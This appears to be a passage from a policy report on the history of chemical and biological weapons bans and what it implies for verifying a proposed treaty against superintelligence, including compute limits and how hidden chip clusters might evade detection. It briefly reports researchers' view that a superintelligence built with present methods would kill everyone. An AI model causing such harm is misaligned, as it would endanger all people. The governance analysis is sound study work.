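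The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, signed at The Hague in July 1899, banned a weapon that nobody yet had in working order. The ban applied only in wars between signatories, and lapsed if a country that hadn't signed joined the fighting. The United States refused to sign. Its naval delegate, Alfred Mahan, thought it illogical to object to gassing men when every navy was prepared to drown them by the hundred.

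On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres, in Belgium, opened cylinders of chlorine along about five miles of front and let the wind carry the gas to the Allied trenches. The Hague declaration covered only projectiles, so Germany could argue that releasing gas from cylinders did not break it. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* nevertheless calls the attack a clear violation of the Hague agreements, which also contained a general ban on poison. According to *Gases in Modern Warfare* (1918), the Allies had received warnings but scarcely believed them because such an attack had seemed so unlikely. The Allies soon used gas too, and both sides went on to fire it in shells, which the declaration plainly covered.

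Gas killed about 90,000 people in the war and injured 1.3 million, according to the medical review *Trauma-toxicology*. About one in fifteen of its casualties died, and it caused roughly 1% of all military deaths. Generals hoped it would break the stalemate in the trenches. *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons* concludes that it never did, although armies used it in nearly every large battle.

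*Can Treaties Abolish Gas Warfare?* (1918) appeared in a British medical weekly less than a month after the armistice. It described the history of such promises as discouraging, since earlier generations had also sworn off war's horrors and then forgotten them.

### Why armies held back in the Second

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war, however an army delivered it, and extended the ban to biological weapons. Members could still make and store unlimited amounts of gas. Many of them, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, also reserved the right to use it against anyone who used it first, so they had promised only not to use it first. The United States signed the protocol but did not ratify it until 1975.

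Italy used mustard gas against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the Geneva Protocol. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, began using gas in China in 1937. During the Second World War, the major powers held enormous stocks of gas but hardly used them on the battlefield, apart from Japan's continuing attacks in China. Historians usually attribute this restraint to deterrence, gas's low military value or moral norms.

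The evidence for deterrence is good. Churchill and Roosevelt both warned publicly that they would retaliate. Germany had nerve agents far deadlier than anything the Allies possessed, but Hitler's advisers wrongly suspected that the Allies had them too. Japan used gas against Chinese troops, who had none to retaliate with, but not against American troops, who did.

Deterrence explains less well why Britain did not use gas in July 1944, when Germany's air force was badly weakened and Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider drenching German cities with it. They advised against it, partly because Germany might still retaliate and partly because they did not expect gas to be decisive. Gas depended on the weather, and troops with masks and some warning could survive it. It also poisoned ground that an attacker wanted to cross, which mattered more in a war of fast-moving armies than it had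 in the trenches. The German army also relied on horses, which are hard to protect from gas.

Moral norms seem the weakest of the three explanations, at least for the men who made the decisions. The German government murdered millions of people with gas in its camps, and Churchill told his chiefs of staff that it was absurd to consider morality in decisions about gas. Norms may have worked more slowly, through officers who disliked gas and planned little for its use, which left armies poorly prepared to use it when it might have helped. Low value and deterrence also reinforced each other, because even a mild threat of retaliation could stop an army from using a weapon it expected little from.

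The Geneva Protocol gave little protection to victims who could not retaliate. *Wound Healing of Cutaneous Sulfur Mustard Injuries* reports evidence or allegations of mustard gas use in 11 conflicts since its first use in 1917, including Egypt's war in Yemen in the 1960s and Iraq's war with Iran in the 1980s. Iraq found gas useful against poorly equipped Iranian infantry, and in March 1988 an Iraqi gas attack killed thousands of people in the Kurdish town of Halabja. Several governments that might have punished Iraq were supporting it against Iran.

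### How the convention works

Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it took effect on 29 April 1997. Members may never develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, use or transfer chemical weapons, and must destroy any they own, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for student delegates. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, enforces the rules and now has 193 members.

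The convention deals with dual use by defining a chemical weapon by its purpose. Chlorine is legal in a waterworks and illegal in a bomb. This covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet, but an inspector cannot see what a factory's owner intends. The convention therefore also has three lists, called schedules, which tell inspectors where to look:

- Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use. Members may make only small amounts, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment.
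- Schedule 2 covers dangerous chemicals that industry uses in modest quantities.
- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that could serve as weapons or ingredients but that industry makes on a large scale.

Companies that make, use or trade listed chemicals above set amounts report this to a national office, which passes the figures to the OPCW. Inspectors then visit a selection of the plants to check whether the reports are right and whether anyone is making Schedule 1 chemicals. They also visit some factories that make no listed chemical but could switch to one. Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, said in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) that inspectors would complete 200 industry visits in 2025, 210 in 2026 and, in 2027, 241, which was the annual target before the Covid pandemic. Several thousand plants are open to inspection, so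 most are not inspected in a given year.

The American chemical industry helped shape the convention and campaigned for it, whereas Bill Joy expected companies to resist inspection to protect their secrets. The industry had a commercial reason to support the convention, because member countries must restrict trade in listed chemicals with non-members. Companies may also cover sensitive equipment and negotiate what inspectors see, as long as they offer another way to show that they are complying.

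#### The inspection nobody has asked for

Routine inspections cover places a country has declared. For everywhere else, the convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the accused country has no right to refuse. It may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land, though it can then take up to 108 hours to let them inside the site's perimeter. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection, so no government has a veto like the one the Soviet Union insisted on keeping in 1946.

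No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. During the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of cheating but never requested an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) calls using the procedure "uncharted territory". Member states have told the OPCW many times to stay ready for such an inspection (OPCW, 2025).

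A government that requests a challenge inspection takes several risks. It may have to reveal how it learned about the site. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused country removed the evidence during those 108 hours, that country can claim to be innocent. It can also demand an inspection in return. A 1998 US law guards against such a demand by letting the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the convention allows no such refusal. The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some cheats even though no country has requested one, but it becomes less believable with each year that passes without a request.

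### Destroying the stockpiles

On 7 July 2023, workers in Kentucky destroyed the last declared American chemical weapon, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin. The OPCW (2023) confirmed that day that all declared stockpiles had been destroyed, a total of 72,304 tonnes since 1997. Eight countries had declared stockpiles, according to India's national authority, the NACWC.

Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and the United States nearly 30,000, together more than nine-tenths of the total. Russia finished destroying its stockpile in 2017. The United States was supposed to take ten years and took 26, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, but the delay did not stop Russia from destroying its weapons. A government does not usually give up a weapon before its rival does if it fears a surprise attack with that weapon,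 which suggests that neither side was much afraid of the other's chemical weapons by then.

The figure covers only the stocks that governments declared. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the convention, and AFP's *US destroys its last chemical weapons* (2023) reports suspicions that four members, Myanmar, Iran, Russia and Syria, had kept undeclared stocks. People also keep finding old weapons. By October 2025, teams in China had recovered 170,762 items that Japan abandoned there, and about 37,000 still awaited verified destruction.

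### Syria's false declaration

In August 2013, the Syrian army fired rockets filled with sarin into Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs, and killed an estimated 1,400 people. The United States threatened air strikes. President Bashar al-Assad joined the convention within weeks, both to avert the strikes and because of Russian pressure. He declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals at 26 locations, and an international operation removed and destroyed them during a civil war.

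Assad kept some of his weapons. His forces attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin in 2017 and Douma with chlorine in 2018, and the United States answered both attacks with air strikes (Flatoff, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026). From 2014 onwards, inspectors repeatedly reported gaps in his declaration but could not make him fill them. In 2018 the OPCW's members voted to let it name the perpetrators of attacks in Syria. In 2021 they took away Syria's vote, the first time they had done this to any member.

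Much of the missing evidence appeared only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government invited inspectors in. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that more than 100 places may have been involved. By March 2026, inspectors had resolved seven of the 26 problems with Syria's declaration. In January, they had travelled to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 suspicious cylinders, which they had asked the government to leave in place. The government wanted to cooperate, but its officials told the inspectors that the cylinders were gone. The next day, officials said that somebody had taken them to a scrapyard on 24 December.

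In May, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including some of the type used at Ghouta. The government corrected its declaration in June, adding a production plant and two storage sites, and the OPCW restored Syria's vote in July, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first since 2014, though these were empty casings, according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*.

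Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, does not expect the declaration to ever be completely accurate. He partly blames Israel, which bombed known chemical weapons sites after Assad fell to keep the weapons from whoever took power next. As with Iran's uranium, the bombing may have destroyed weapons, but it also made the rest harder to account for.

### Poisonings and tear gas

In March 2018, only months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, Russian agents used a Novichok, one of a family of Soviet nerve agents, against the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. Skripal survived, but Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection with him, was exposed to the poison that summer and died. The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a Novichok in 2020. He died in prison in 2024, and in February 2026 five European governments said that samples from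 his body contained epibatidine, a poison first found in a frog. Russia denies responsibility for any of this.

Western countries expelled more than a hundred Russian diplomats after Salisbury, and in 2019 the convention's members, including Russia, added Novichoks to Schedule 1. Epibatidine is not on any of the schedules. Arias told the five governments that this made no difference, because any toxic chemical used to kill is a chemical weapon. Defining weapons by purpose therefore allowed the law to cover poisons it didn't list, but factory inspections could not be expected to find the very small amount an assassin needs.

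The largest current dispute is over tear gas, which police may use and armies may not. Ukraine says that Russian forces have used munitions containing dangerous chemicals 14,189 times since February 2023, and that 3,664 of its soldiers sought medical help (UA.News, *Rosja użyła broni chemicznej na froncie ponad 14 tysięcy razy*, 2026). Laboratories chosen by the OPCW found tear gas in samples from the front three times in 2024 and 2025, but had no mandate to determine who had used it. On 17 November 2026, Ukraine published an investigation, conducted with the OPCW's help, of one grenade that a drone dropped into a trench in September 2024. The investigation was the first to tie the gas to the Russian military (Quell, *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*, 2026).

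Russia calls the accusations groundless and says Ukraine is the one using chemicals, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*. Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* reports that 34 countries and the European Union called for the OPCW to identify those responsible. OPCW staff cannot do this on their own initiative because their power to name perpetrators covers only Syria unless members extend it. The members did deny Russia a seat on the Executive Council for the fourth time in a row, with 46 votes against more than 110 each for Poland and Estonia, but that is a minor penalty if tear gas is helping Russia win ground.

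### Aum Shinrikyo

In June 1994 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, and on 20 March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo subway. The two attacks killed about twenty people, and thousands went to hospital. Japan had signed the convention, but it was not yet in force, and even if it had been, the sect would not have declared its laboratory.

The case partly supports Joy's fear that small groups could acquire the destructive power of states. But Aum was a large organization with trained scientists, a great deal of money and its own production building, and it still failed to produce anything close to what an army could. Ordinary explosives have often killed more people with much less effort.

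The convention relies on its members' police to stop such groups. Each government must make chemical weapons a crime at home, but 62 of the 193 members still had no such law or only part of one in late 2025. Even a good law would not have been enough in Japan, where the police had grounds for suspicion before the Tokyo attack but moved too slowly.

### A weapon armies could spare

A skeptic of a ban on advanced AI can reasonably argue that governments gave up gas because they no longer needed it. When the superpowers agreed in 1990 to stop making it and destroy most of their stocks, both had nuclear weapons and increasingly accurate conventional ones. Countries that valued gas more were slower to give it up. Syria had regarded its arsenal as an answer to Israel's nuclear weapons, and Egypt still refuses to join the convention while Israel has nuclear weapons. Frontier AI is nearly the opposite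 case, since governments and companies are competing to get more of it.

Chemical weapons have some military use, so the argument from low value can go too far. Two superpowers stored some 70,000 tonnes of them for decades, so they must have seen some use for them. Iraq found gas useful, and Assad used it against people sheltering in cellars, whom ordinary shells could not easily reach. According to Ukraine, Russian troops similarly use tear gas to drive soldiers out of trenches and into the line of fire. Almost no armies use gas this way, although most could.

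The convention's treatment of industry gives supporters of an AI ban a stronger argument. Inspectors visit chemical plants in countries that distrust each other, and the chemical industry still makes fertiliser, plastics and medicines. McGinnis and others thought inspection would be hopeless where civilian and military work look alike. The OPCW manages it by monitoring a short list of the chemicals that matter most, and a draft treaty against superintelligence borrows from its methods. By contrast, the members of the biological weapons treaty never agreed on inspectors.

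But those inspectors did not find all of Assad's chemical weapons while he was in power. He deceived them for eleven years and still lost his country. The ban survived largely because a hidden stock of gas could not win a war against a strong opponent. If a government hid a superintelligence project for even one year, its rivals might have no chance to make up for failing to detect it.

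## The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction. The Soviet Union signed it, became one of its three official custodians, and then secretly expanded what was probably the largest biological weapons programme in history.

### Why Nixon gave them up

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. Nixon (1969), in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, warned of "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including global epidemics. He limited future work to defence, such as vaccines. On chemical weapons, he promised only not to use them first. In February 1970 he also gave up toxins, the poisons that living things produce.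 The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next three years, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*.

Nixon abandoned the American programme just as it had begun to succeed, after 25 years of work. But generals had little use for a weapon that took days to act, depended on the wind and might infect their own troops, and they also had nuclear weapons. In a statement the same day, Nixon (1969) said the decision would not leave the country open to surprise by an enemy who ignored such limits. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying privately that he would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

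Some of Nixon's advisers also thought that giving up biological weapons would help preserve the American lead in weapons that few other countries could afford. Biological weapons were cheap, so by perfecting them the United States was showing poorer countries how to get a substitute for the atomic bomb. Bill Joy later cited the decision as a precedent for relinquishing dangerous technology, but Nixon thought the United States could do without the weapons he gave up.

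In 1975 a Senate inquiry learned that CIA officers had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite the order.

### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had proposed a ban on biological weapons earlier in 1969, and only Canada had backed it before Nixon did. The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical weapons in the same treaty, but dropped this condition in 1971. Governments signed the convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It had 189 members by September 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025).

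Members of the convention may not develop, make, stockpile, acquire or transfer biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. They also may not have weapons for delivering them. The convention does not expressly forbid using biological weapons in war, which the Geneva Protocol had already banned. It does not forbid research either, so a laboratory may study a dangerous disease to defend against it.

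Nobody checks whether members obey the ban. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation. The first such complaint came in 2022, when Russia made accusations about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine and the Council declined to investigate. Members also agreed in the 1980s to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories, but many don't send them. The negotiators accepted such weak enforcement in 1972 largely because they thought a country would gain little by cheating.

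### Biopreparat

Soviet leaders began enlarging their programme within about two years of signing the ban. They created an organisation called Biopreparat, which outwardly made vaccines and other medicines. Some of its institutes did make them, but its secret purpose was to apply the new science of genetic engineering to weapons. Ken Alibek, its deputy director, said that it employed more than 30,000 people at its peak, and that the whole programme, including the army's own laboratories, employed about 60,000. Only 1,000 to 2,000 of Biopreparat's scientists were experts on deadly diseases, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

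Soviet officials seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating too. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas spent more than a decade interviewing former weapons scientists and others for a history of the Soviet programme. They think this false belief may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). American intelligence had run a deception campaign that may have strengthened the Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended, according to Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The Soviet government ran its own campaign from 1949, accusing the United States of using biological weapons, most famously in the Korean War. Leitenberg told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that every accusation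 was a fabrication.

#### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began dying of anthrax after a leak from a military laboratory. At least 64 died. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB seized hospital records. The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, during the convention's first review conference in Geneva, and the Soviet government again blamed meat.

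The lie was believable because livestock in the region did catch anthrax. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged the Nixon administration to renounce biological weapons, studied the explanation during the 1980s and found it plausible. In 1988 he helped arrange for Soviet doctors to present it to American scientists.

Meselson later led the team that disproved the bad-meat explanation. The team had tissue samples that two local pathologists had hidden from the KGB, and in 1992 and 1993 it also interviewed survivors and victims' families to map where people had been during the day in early April 1979. Most of the victims had been in a narrow strip running downwind from the laboratory, which bad meat could not explain. The team published its findings in 1994, fifteen years after the outbreak.

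#### The defectors

American and British intelligence agencies had suspected the Soviet Union for years. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and revealed that the programme was ten times larger than either government had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The two governments privately pressed Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 he let their experts visit four institutes, where their hosts hid equipment and evaded questions.

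Alibek helped to organise that deception. In December 1991 he joined a return visit to American sites. He expected to find the rival programme that had justified his own, but saw disused buildings. He left for the United States the next year and described what he had worked on.

President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in April 1992 and ordered it shut down, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. The following month he admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which happened while he was the region's Communist Party chief.

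The programme therefore remained unproved for 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the convention, and an official admission took 20 years. Neither satellites nor the treaty's procedures had exposed it. If Biopreparat had about 30,000 employees for 15 years before its first important defection, each employee's chance of defecting in a given year was about one in 450,000. Most of them knew little worth telling, and Soviet citizens could seldom travel abroad, so a project in an open society would probably leak sooner.

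The encyclopedia article *Soviet biological weapons program* quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as writing that Yeltsin's order "was, however, not obeyed". Russia agreed in September 1992 to exchange visits with the United States and Britain, but the visits stopped within a few years. Outsiders do not know what has happened since 1992 at three Russian military laboratories. Despite Yeltsin's admission, the Russian government again denies that the Soviet programme existed.

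### The protocol that failed

In 1995 members of the convention began negotiating a supplementary treaty, or protocol, that would have added inspections. The 2001 draft would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and some factories. A new organisation would have visited a random selection of these and investigated suspicious sites at short notice.

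On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other negotiators that the United States would not support the draft and that changing it would not help. He argued that inspectors would not catch cheats, because the same equipment can serve a weapons programme or an ordinary laboratory. He also argued that inspectors might learn companies' trade secrets and the weak points in America's defences against biological attack.

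Closer inspection would have answered the first objection but strengthened the second. This is the conflict Coe and Vaynman describe. American drug companies had lobbied against random visits, while chemical companies had campaigned for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The US government also had work it did not want to explain. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the Pentagon had built a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy, to learn how easily terrorists might build one. The factory had made only harmless microbes. The CIA had separately built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. Officials called both projects defensive, and they may well have been, but the United States would have been quick to accuse another country caught doing the same.

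Other governments had also obstructed the talks. Iran and several developing countries wanted the protocol to weaken controls on exports of biological equipment, and Russia wanted definitions that others feared would narrow the ban. Because the United States rejected the draft first, nobody found out whether these governments would have accepted it.

That autumn, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. The protocol would probably not have stopped him, since he was allowed to work with anthrax. In December, on the last day of a review conference, the United States proposed to end the negotiators' mandate permanently. The other members refused, and the conference adjourned for a year.

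### The talks in 2026

Members did not put verification back on the agenda until 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. In September 2025, President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised governments to worry less about the details and use the political opening. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (The Trench, 2026) was more critical, noting that Trump had spent under two minutes on the subject.

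AI could help compare governments' reports with scientific papers, trade records and satellite images, but outsiders would still need to be let into the laboratories. *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, published by Georgetown Security Studies Review, points out that AI cannot create a verification system that the convention's members have not agreed to.

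The working group decides by consensus, and it missed its chance to finish in December 2025. By the end of its August 2026 session, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The figure overstates how close the talks are to success, because governments can withdraw their agreement to any paragraph until they adopt the whole text.

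The draft report would not create an inspectorate either, only a body to advise on science, another to promote cooperation, and a group to discuss verification. Even these plans are contentious. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie, who has long reported on these meetings, describes American questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification, and objections from Iran and Russia in recent sessions. In September, however, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called a legally binding protocol with effective verification a priority, Interfax reported. Governments are also still arguing about export controls, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

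The working group holds its last scheduled session from 7 to 11 December 2026 and is due to report to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about a deal but warned that without one "the whole process risks imploding".

### Why chemistry got inspectors

In 2023 Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, proposed a general explanation of why some technologies are so hard to control. Nearly all military technology has civilian counterparts, so they asked how hard it is to tell military work from civilian work and how many other uses the technology has. CISAC's *Dual Use Deception* (2024) summarises their explanation.

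An agreement needs close inspection if military and civilian work look alike. But if armed forces and businesses use the technology widely, inspectors will also see much that is unrelated to the agreement. Governments can usually manage either problem alone. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination a "dead zone" for arms control, and they tested the idea on 24 military technologies.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
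|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several treaties | Warships: limits that rivals could check by spying |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel: intrusive inspections | Biotechnology, drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites: almost no agreements |

A uranium enrichment plant can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so inspectors have to look inside, but they learn little there about the country's tanks or aircraft. A ban on anti-satellite weapons is harder to verify. A spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one, and by the 1980s American forces relied on satellites for so much that letting Soviet inspectors examine them seemed an unacceptable risk. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989.

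Vaynman and Volpe put chemical weapons in the same group as nuclear fuel. Only specialised military units handle chemical weapons, so inspecting for them reveals little about the rest of the armed forces. The chemical industry is enormous, but the Chemical Weapons Convention's short lists of chemicals and its protections for trade secrets keep inspections manageable.

A ban on biological weapons is hard to verify because the same laboratory can work on a vaccine or a weapon. Microbes also multiply, so an inspector who counts everything in the freezer still doesn't know how much the laboratory could make next month. Inspections of biodefence laboratories could also reveal which attacks a country could not withstand.

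The explanation convincingly covers why biological inspections are harder, but it does not show that they were impossible. Vaynman and Volpe describe biological weapons as a specialised military tool and chemistry as used throughout the economy, so the two cases are more alike than the table suggests. Timing and lobbying mattered too. Negotiators finished the chemical convention just after the Cold War with the support of American industry, while the biological protocol reached a new American administration that distrusted such treaties. Vaynman and Volpe also count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for their theory because its verification is so poor, which makes the theory rather hard to refute.

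### Hiding inside a ban on AI

Vaynman and Volpe put large general-purpose AI models in the dead zone. Military and civilian AI may differ only in their code, and inspecting that code could reveal secrets about many weapons and products at once. They think governments might do better to regulate particular weapons that use AI, or harmful behaviour, instead of the technology itself. This could work for autonomous drones, but it would be little use against a superintelligence that was dangerous as soon as somebody built it, because rules on behaviour are enforced only after someone breaks them.

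A narrower ban might avoid some of these difficulties. Nuclear inspections do so by concentrating on bomb fuel instead of everything connected with atomic energy. An AI ban could similarly concentrate on the largest training runs, but the data centres that carry them out also serve ordinary customers, so inspectors would still have to protect many commercial secrets.

Biopreparat is a powerful example for people who expect a ban on superintelligence to fail. The Soviet government signed a treaty, employed tens of thousands of people to break it, and got away with it for 17 years. Satellites could photograph the buildings but not what people were doing inside, and the same would be true of a data centre. There might also be fewer defectors if AI did most of the research. The main advantage of an AI ban is that a frontier project needs a vast number of specialised chips and a great deal of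 electricity, whereas a biological laboratory can be small.

On the other hand, most countries have kept the promise. Iraq had a biological weapons programme after signing the convention, and South Africa had one as a full member. The US government says that Russia and North Korea have programmes now. The list is short for a weapon much cheaper than a nuclear bomb. Guthrie argues that the spread of biological weapons that many people had feared did not happen, and gives the convention a large part of the credit. The exact share is hard to judge because most governments never wanted these weapons much. They want advanced AI a great deal, so a ban on it may be harder to keep.

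Even an unverified ban limits what people can do openly. No government admits to having biological weapons today, and no company can raise money to develop them, advertise for staff or sell them to the Pentagon. Frontier AI companies depend on doing all of these things. A ban on superintelligence could therefore end the commercial race even if some secret government projects went undetected. Whether that would be enough depends on how far a secret project could get without the investors, customers and published research that companies have now.

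The case also shows that an honest government gains little from a promise nobody can check. The United States did end its program, but Soviet officials continued to believe it had not, and Alibek changed his mind only after walking through the empty buildings. A government that gave up work on superintelligence would have the same difficulty convincing its rivals unless it let them inspect its facilities.

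## A drafted treaty against superintelligence and how it would be checked

Researchers have drafted several treaties against superintelligence, but no government has adopted one. The fullest, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. Scher, Abecassis and their two colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, whose leaders expect that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until somebody worked out how to build it safely, which the four researchers think might take decades.

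The draft limits AI mainly by counting the arithmetic operations (FLOP) a computer performs to train a model. Training means adjusting a model's weights until it performs well, and models trained with more FLOP tend to be more capable. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

| Training run | Rule |
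|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Needs approval in advance, and inspectors monitor it |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that existed before the treaty, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Forbidden |

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had proposed the same ban above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, with regulation starting at 10<sup>21</sup>.

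Developers had already passed the upper limit by 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train its V3 model, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because they expect that, by the time a treaty takes effect, better methods will produce more capable models with the same amount of computation. The treaty would let companies keep running their existing models.

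An Executive Council would govern the treaty. Its first members would be the United States and China, which could admit others. Both would have to agree before the council did anything, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that handled daily work. For a training run between the two limits, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the data centre and give written permission, after checking that the code used only methods on an approved list.

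An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was more like the United Nations, with a council of 15 countries that decided most matters by majority vote. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of the institute's leaders. Scher and colleagues defend their smaller council by arguing that the agreement depends on the two leading AI powers and that a small council can act faster. But in their version, amendments would take effect as soon as the council agreed to them, so two governments could rewrite the treaty for everyone else, which might not reassure people who fear that a few will control AI.

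Members would not sell AI chips, or the machines for making them, to countries that stayed out. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, members would normally begin with sanctions but could go as far as sabotage or military attack, as governments have against nuclear programmes. Members would agree in advance not to treat such attacks on one another as aggression, but an outsider would not have agreed to this. A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but would have to hand over or disable its large collections of chips and could still face attack afterwards.

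The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that governments that understood the danger would not want to race. Its page *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* concedes that a government might be reckless enough to race if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. With the illustrative payoffs given earlier, a government would also gain by cheating on a restrained rival if the risk were 5%.

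### Why sixteen chips

A limit on training can't be enforced if people can train forbidden models on unmonitored chips. The draft therefore requires any collection of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be kept at a declared and monitored site. The H100 is a chip from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and an "H100-equivalent" is the same amount of computing power from any chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would break the rule by accident.

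One H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the draft's standard. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they average half that speed. Sixteen H100s would then do 16 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.5, or 8 × 10<sup>15</sup>, operations per second. At that rate, 10<sup>22</sup> operations would take 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks, and 10<sup>24</sup> would take about four years.

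| H100-equivalents | Time to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years |
| 100 | 2 days | 8 months |
| 1,600 | 3.5 hours | 2 weeks |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2 days |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours |

Scher and colleagues give times half as long (7.3 days and two years for 16 chips) because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which the same chips do twice as fast.

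Someone with 16 chips could therefore exceed the lower limit within weeks but would need years to exceed the upper one. A hidden cluster of 1,600 chips could exceed the upper limit, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, in two weeks. That would not in itself be a catastrophe, since dozens of models had passed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by 2025 without becoming superintelligent. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would take the same cluster about 40 years. Setting the upper limit this low gives inspectors a margin for error, but better algorithms would reduce that margin.

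### Finding and tracking the chips

Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect any with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The hidden cluster of 1,600 chips is in the uncertain range. At 700 watts each, they would draw about 1.1 megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories.

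Governments would start by ordering owners to report their chips, then compare the reports with manufacturers' sales records. They would use satellites to look for large power lines and waste heat. Inspectors would visit sites that used a suspicious amount of electricity, including aluminium smelters, which could have been converted into data centres. They would also interview the technicians who build and cool data centres. Large data centres could stay where they were, under the same owners. Owners of smaller clusters would have to move their chips into shared sites, but could keep using them remotely.

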